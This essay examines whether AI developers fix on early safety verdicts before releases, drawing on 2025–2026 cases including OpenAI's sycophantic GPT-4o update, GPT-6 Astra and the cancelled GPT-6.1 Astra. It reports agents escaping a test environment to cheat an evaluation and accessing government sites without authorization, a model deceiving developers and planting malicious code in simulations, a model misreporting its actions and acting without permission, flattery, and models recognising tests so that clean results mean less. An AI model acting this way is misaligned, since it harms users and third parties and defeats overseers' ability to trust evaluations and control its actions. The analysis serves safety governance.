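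OpenAI's point about automation is fair but limited. A computer can run tests in an hour that once took people weeks, so the number of days doesn't measure how much testing a company did. But if automated tests take up most of a short testing period, less time is left for slower work such as red-teaming. A short testing period is a reason to expect mistakes, though it doesn't prove that anyone made one.

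A developer can also settle part of the question before testing starts, by classifying its model. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually comes with a new model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 wasn't a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI checked only potentially frontier models for their ability to cause severe harm. This saves effort on models plainly weaker than earlier ones, but if the label is wrong, perhaps nobody will run the test that would reveal the mistake.

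### Testers' misgivings about the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its review, in more detail than companies usually give.

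OpenAI checked the update in several ways. Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and conversation. In what staff called "vibe checks", expert testers talked with the model to see whether it behaved well. Safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

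The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured it.

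OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

That seems right, but mainly because of what the A/B test measured. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model could do at least as well as a sound one in such a test. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the update, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings, so to some extent the company was checking whether the model could do what it had just been trained to do.

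Suppose there is a 20% chance that an update is sycophantic, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a sycophantic update does well in the A/B test 90% of the time and a sound one 80%. A good result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, which slightly raises the chance of sycophancy, to 22%. If testers are three times as likely to feel that something is off when an update is sycophantic, their misgivings raise the chance from 22% to 46%.

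In an example with invented numbers, someone who took the A/B test as strong evidence of quality might think a good result four times as likely from a sound update as from a flawed one. She would end at 16%, even after giving the testers' misgivings full weight. She would be wrong about what the test can show, whichever result she heard first.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was freezing when it had favourable results and discounted the testers' warning, because freezing depends on the order of the evidence and OpenAI doesn't say when the testers raised their doubts. It normally ran A/B tests only once it believed a model was potentially an improvement, so some people already had a favourable view by then. However, the A/B test came late in the process. If the testers had raised their doubts before it, the company let later evidence overrule earlier evidence, which is the opposite of a primacy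 effect.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline either. Commercial interest may have played a part, since a company has a reason to believe that its popular product is a good one. But the testers' warning was vague, and we don't know how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they had misgivings about every update, launching this one anyway was more reasonable than it looks now.

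OpenAI reversed course quickly. It finished the roll-out on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, changed the model's instructions that night, and began restoring the old version on Monday. People who had frozen on the judgment that the model was good enough to launch would probably have taken longer to abandon it. But the new evidence was very strong, and some of it came from users, whose opinion the company already trusted.

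Afterward, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the measurements looked good. This should make it easier for a tester with a vague worry to stop a launch, but somebody still has to decide which worries to take seriously.

### A release that nobody can undo

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it would not be able to undo the release of the open-weight model it was preparing that summer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy.

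OpenAI had already missed one planned release date for its open-source model when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch again about a week before the next one. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and didn't know how much. He pointed out that nobody can take weights back after release. OpenAI released the weights that August.

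This is what Kruglanski's theory predicts when people fear being wrong. It is also sensible, because further testing is more useful when a mistake can't be undone. The delay shows that an approaching deadline doesn't always force a decision, at least when the chief executive wants to wait. But Altman didn't name any result that had changed anyone's mind, so we can't tell whether the company was open to bad news or hadn't finished testing.

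### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, at which it had promised to pause development until it had worked out further safeguards.

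According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any of its AI development over safety. The company was also dealing with a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the site to cheat on an evaluation, though Astra wasn't involved.

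OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that a limited number of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities.

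Here the early judgment was alarm about what the model could do. If OpenAI's staff had frozen on that judgment, they should have been hard to reassure. Instead, they kept their view of the model's capabilities but decided that the new protections made it safe enough to release. A reasonable developer would do this if the protections worked, but a developer that badly wanted to launch would be quick to believe that they did. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know how long testers had with the finished protections and how hard they tried to get around them.

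In August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported this less than three weeks before the launch. A developer has good reason to update an old policy, but doing so while a model is near one of the policy's thresholds gives people who want to launch the model a chance to loosen the rules. OpenAI still gave Astra the Critical label in September.

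More evidence came after the launch. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) describes some of these attacks in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The model invented identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into shared projects.

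The next day, OpenAI added a new product to the model's system card called "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. This extended the model's use just after a government body had published evidence against it. OpenAI must have planned the product well before, and it may have known about the institute's results and judged its protections good enough. Freezing could explain the decision, since by then the company had a public verdict to defend. Commercial interest could also explain it, and the public record doesn't favour either explanation.

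However, staff kept checking the model after its release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected some of the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier evaluation had a setup error. It also reported results on updated versions of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

The best evidence against the worry about fixed verdicts comes from the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026, but on 28 September the company said it would not release the model because of concerns its researchers had raised in testing.

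OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained in an interview why the company did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it did worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

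The theory predicts that people will ignore bad news in roughly this situation. The launch was close, the model was better than earlier ones at difficult tasks, and OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was the next day. Jackson notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also answers the suspicion that the announcement was meant to attract investors, pointing out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

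Other circumstances made it easier to say no, though. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another scandal could have hurt the company more than a late product. OpenAI also planned to build later versions from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it gave up weeks of sales rather than the whole investment.

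We also don't know whether anyone had concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe before the bad results came in, because a company can plan a release date before judging safety. If the alignment tests were among the first that staff ran, nobody had to change their mind, and this provides little evidence about freezing. The case does show that commercial interest doesn't always decide the outcome.

Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests another way an early verdict could last. If a developer mainly asks whether a new model is worse than the one already on sale, the old model becomes the standard, and nobody has to ask whether it was safe enough itself. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that the AI Security Institute published its findings about GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. But Jain also spoke of a "bar", so OpenAI may well have had an absolute standard too.

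### Anthropic's delays and waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also said that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each one before using it for research on making future models more capable.

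Anthropic delayed training to give staff time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he was willing to extend it. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In February Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind. In August it said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By November it had become more cautious, though no public disaster had forced it to. It had decided that the next generation required a higher standard than it could then meet.

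Some people doubt that the delay made much difference. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models, in which case it would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

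The timing of the delay matters more than its length in assessing whether people become fixed on a verdict. Anthropic acted before the model existed, so nobody had a verdict to hold on to. The decision is good evidence that a developer under commercial pressure can give itself more time, but it can't show how the same people would treat an alarming result a few days before a launch.

### Would a minimum testing period help?

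If companies are cutting tests short, an obvious remedy is a minimum testing period that they cannot shorten to meet a launch date. Amodei suggests a similar rule for research inside AI companies. The law would forbid a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend this period.

His main aim is to stop AI systems from building ever better versions of themselves too quickly for people to keep up. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Amodei's separate testing proposals would require independent tests and let evaluators work inside companies with roughly the access employees have.

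A fixed period appeals to people who fear that a company left to itself will decide too soon. Some insiders clearly share this fear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who say that AI's power is outrunning human control dangerously fast. Their testimony is useful for understanding what insiders expect, but it isn't evidence that reviewers freeze on early judgments. If anything, it suggests that many people inside these companies have not concluded that their models are safe, and that the important question is whether anyone listens to them.

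On Kruglanski's account, a minimum period should reduce the need for closure at first. If nobody can launch before day 60, a reviewer gains little by being certain on day 5. But she could still form an impression on day 5 and keep it. Day 60 would also soon become a deadline, with customers and colleagues planning around it.

A minimum period would help most when the problem is a lack of testing capacity, as with the dangerous abilities that the GPT-4 tester said took two months to find. It would have helped less with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI already had the testers' warning but trusted other evidence more, and running the same A/B test for sixty days would mostly have confirmed that people like flattery.

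### How much a clean test is worth

Models sometimes behave differently in use than they did in tests. OpenAI reports that a model built to work on its own for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. Staff noticed because they had limited and monitored its use inside the company. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored access.

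This is a good example of people giving up a favourable verdict. Changing their minds was easier because they had released the model only to colleagues and were watching for trouble. OpenAI chose to publish the story, and a company is less likely to publicise a case in which it ignored such a warning.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the evaluations companies publish before a release may often not represent how people have actually used the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He bases this on recent incidents, several of which involved models that companies were running internally with safeguards turned off.

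Another reason to distrust a clean result is that models now often suspect they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

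Suppose a safe model passes an alignment test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 19% of the time, so a pass is five times as likely from a safe model. If there was a 10% chance before the test that the model was unsafe, a pass lowers it to about 2%. But suppose an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then behaves as well as a safe one. It then passes 57% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 6%. If it recognises the test 96% of the time, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to 9.7%.

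The last figure is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure or behaving any differently. The problem also affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, although a model could deliberately do badly on ability tests too.

When a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens bad results less than good ones. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found GPT-6 Astra's attacks concerning even though the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which might suggest it was only playing along. He was concerned because the model was unsure and also attacked targets it had said were real. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its alignment tests, so these tests can still catch problems.

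This makes it more dangerous for a release team to settle on an early answer. Someone who seizes on a clean alignment test today may be relying on much weaker evidence than the same result would have provided a few years ago. A reviewer who gives that first result its old weight will be too confident, even if she treats later evidence fairly.

### What the record leaves out

Measurements of evaluators' need for closure are missing, and there also seems to be no public log of when evaluators formed their verdicts. We know when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but not when anyone there first thought it was safe to release. Without that date, nobody can tell which results came before the verdict.

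The published cases are also a poor sample. A mistaken release can become news because users notice it, as with the GPT-4o update, but a mistaken delay may never come to light, because public use can't show that a model is harmless while it stays inside the company. Correct early verdicts attract little attention, so we can't tell how often early verdicts are wrong. Outsiders have even less evidence when a company publishes no system card, as with GPT-4.1.

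Much of what we know comes from the companies, often from one executive or one blog post written after the outcome was clear. The people giving these accounts may be honest and still misremember how firmly they believed something a month earlier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

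Outsiders usually see only a developer's final judgment, whereas Ask and Granhag recorded both the Swedish investigators' first and last views of the suspect.
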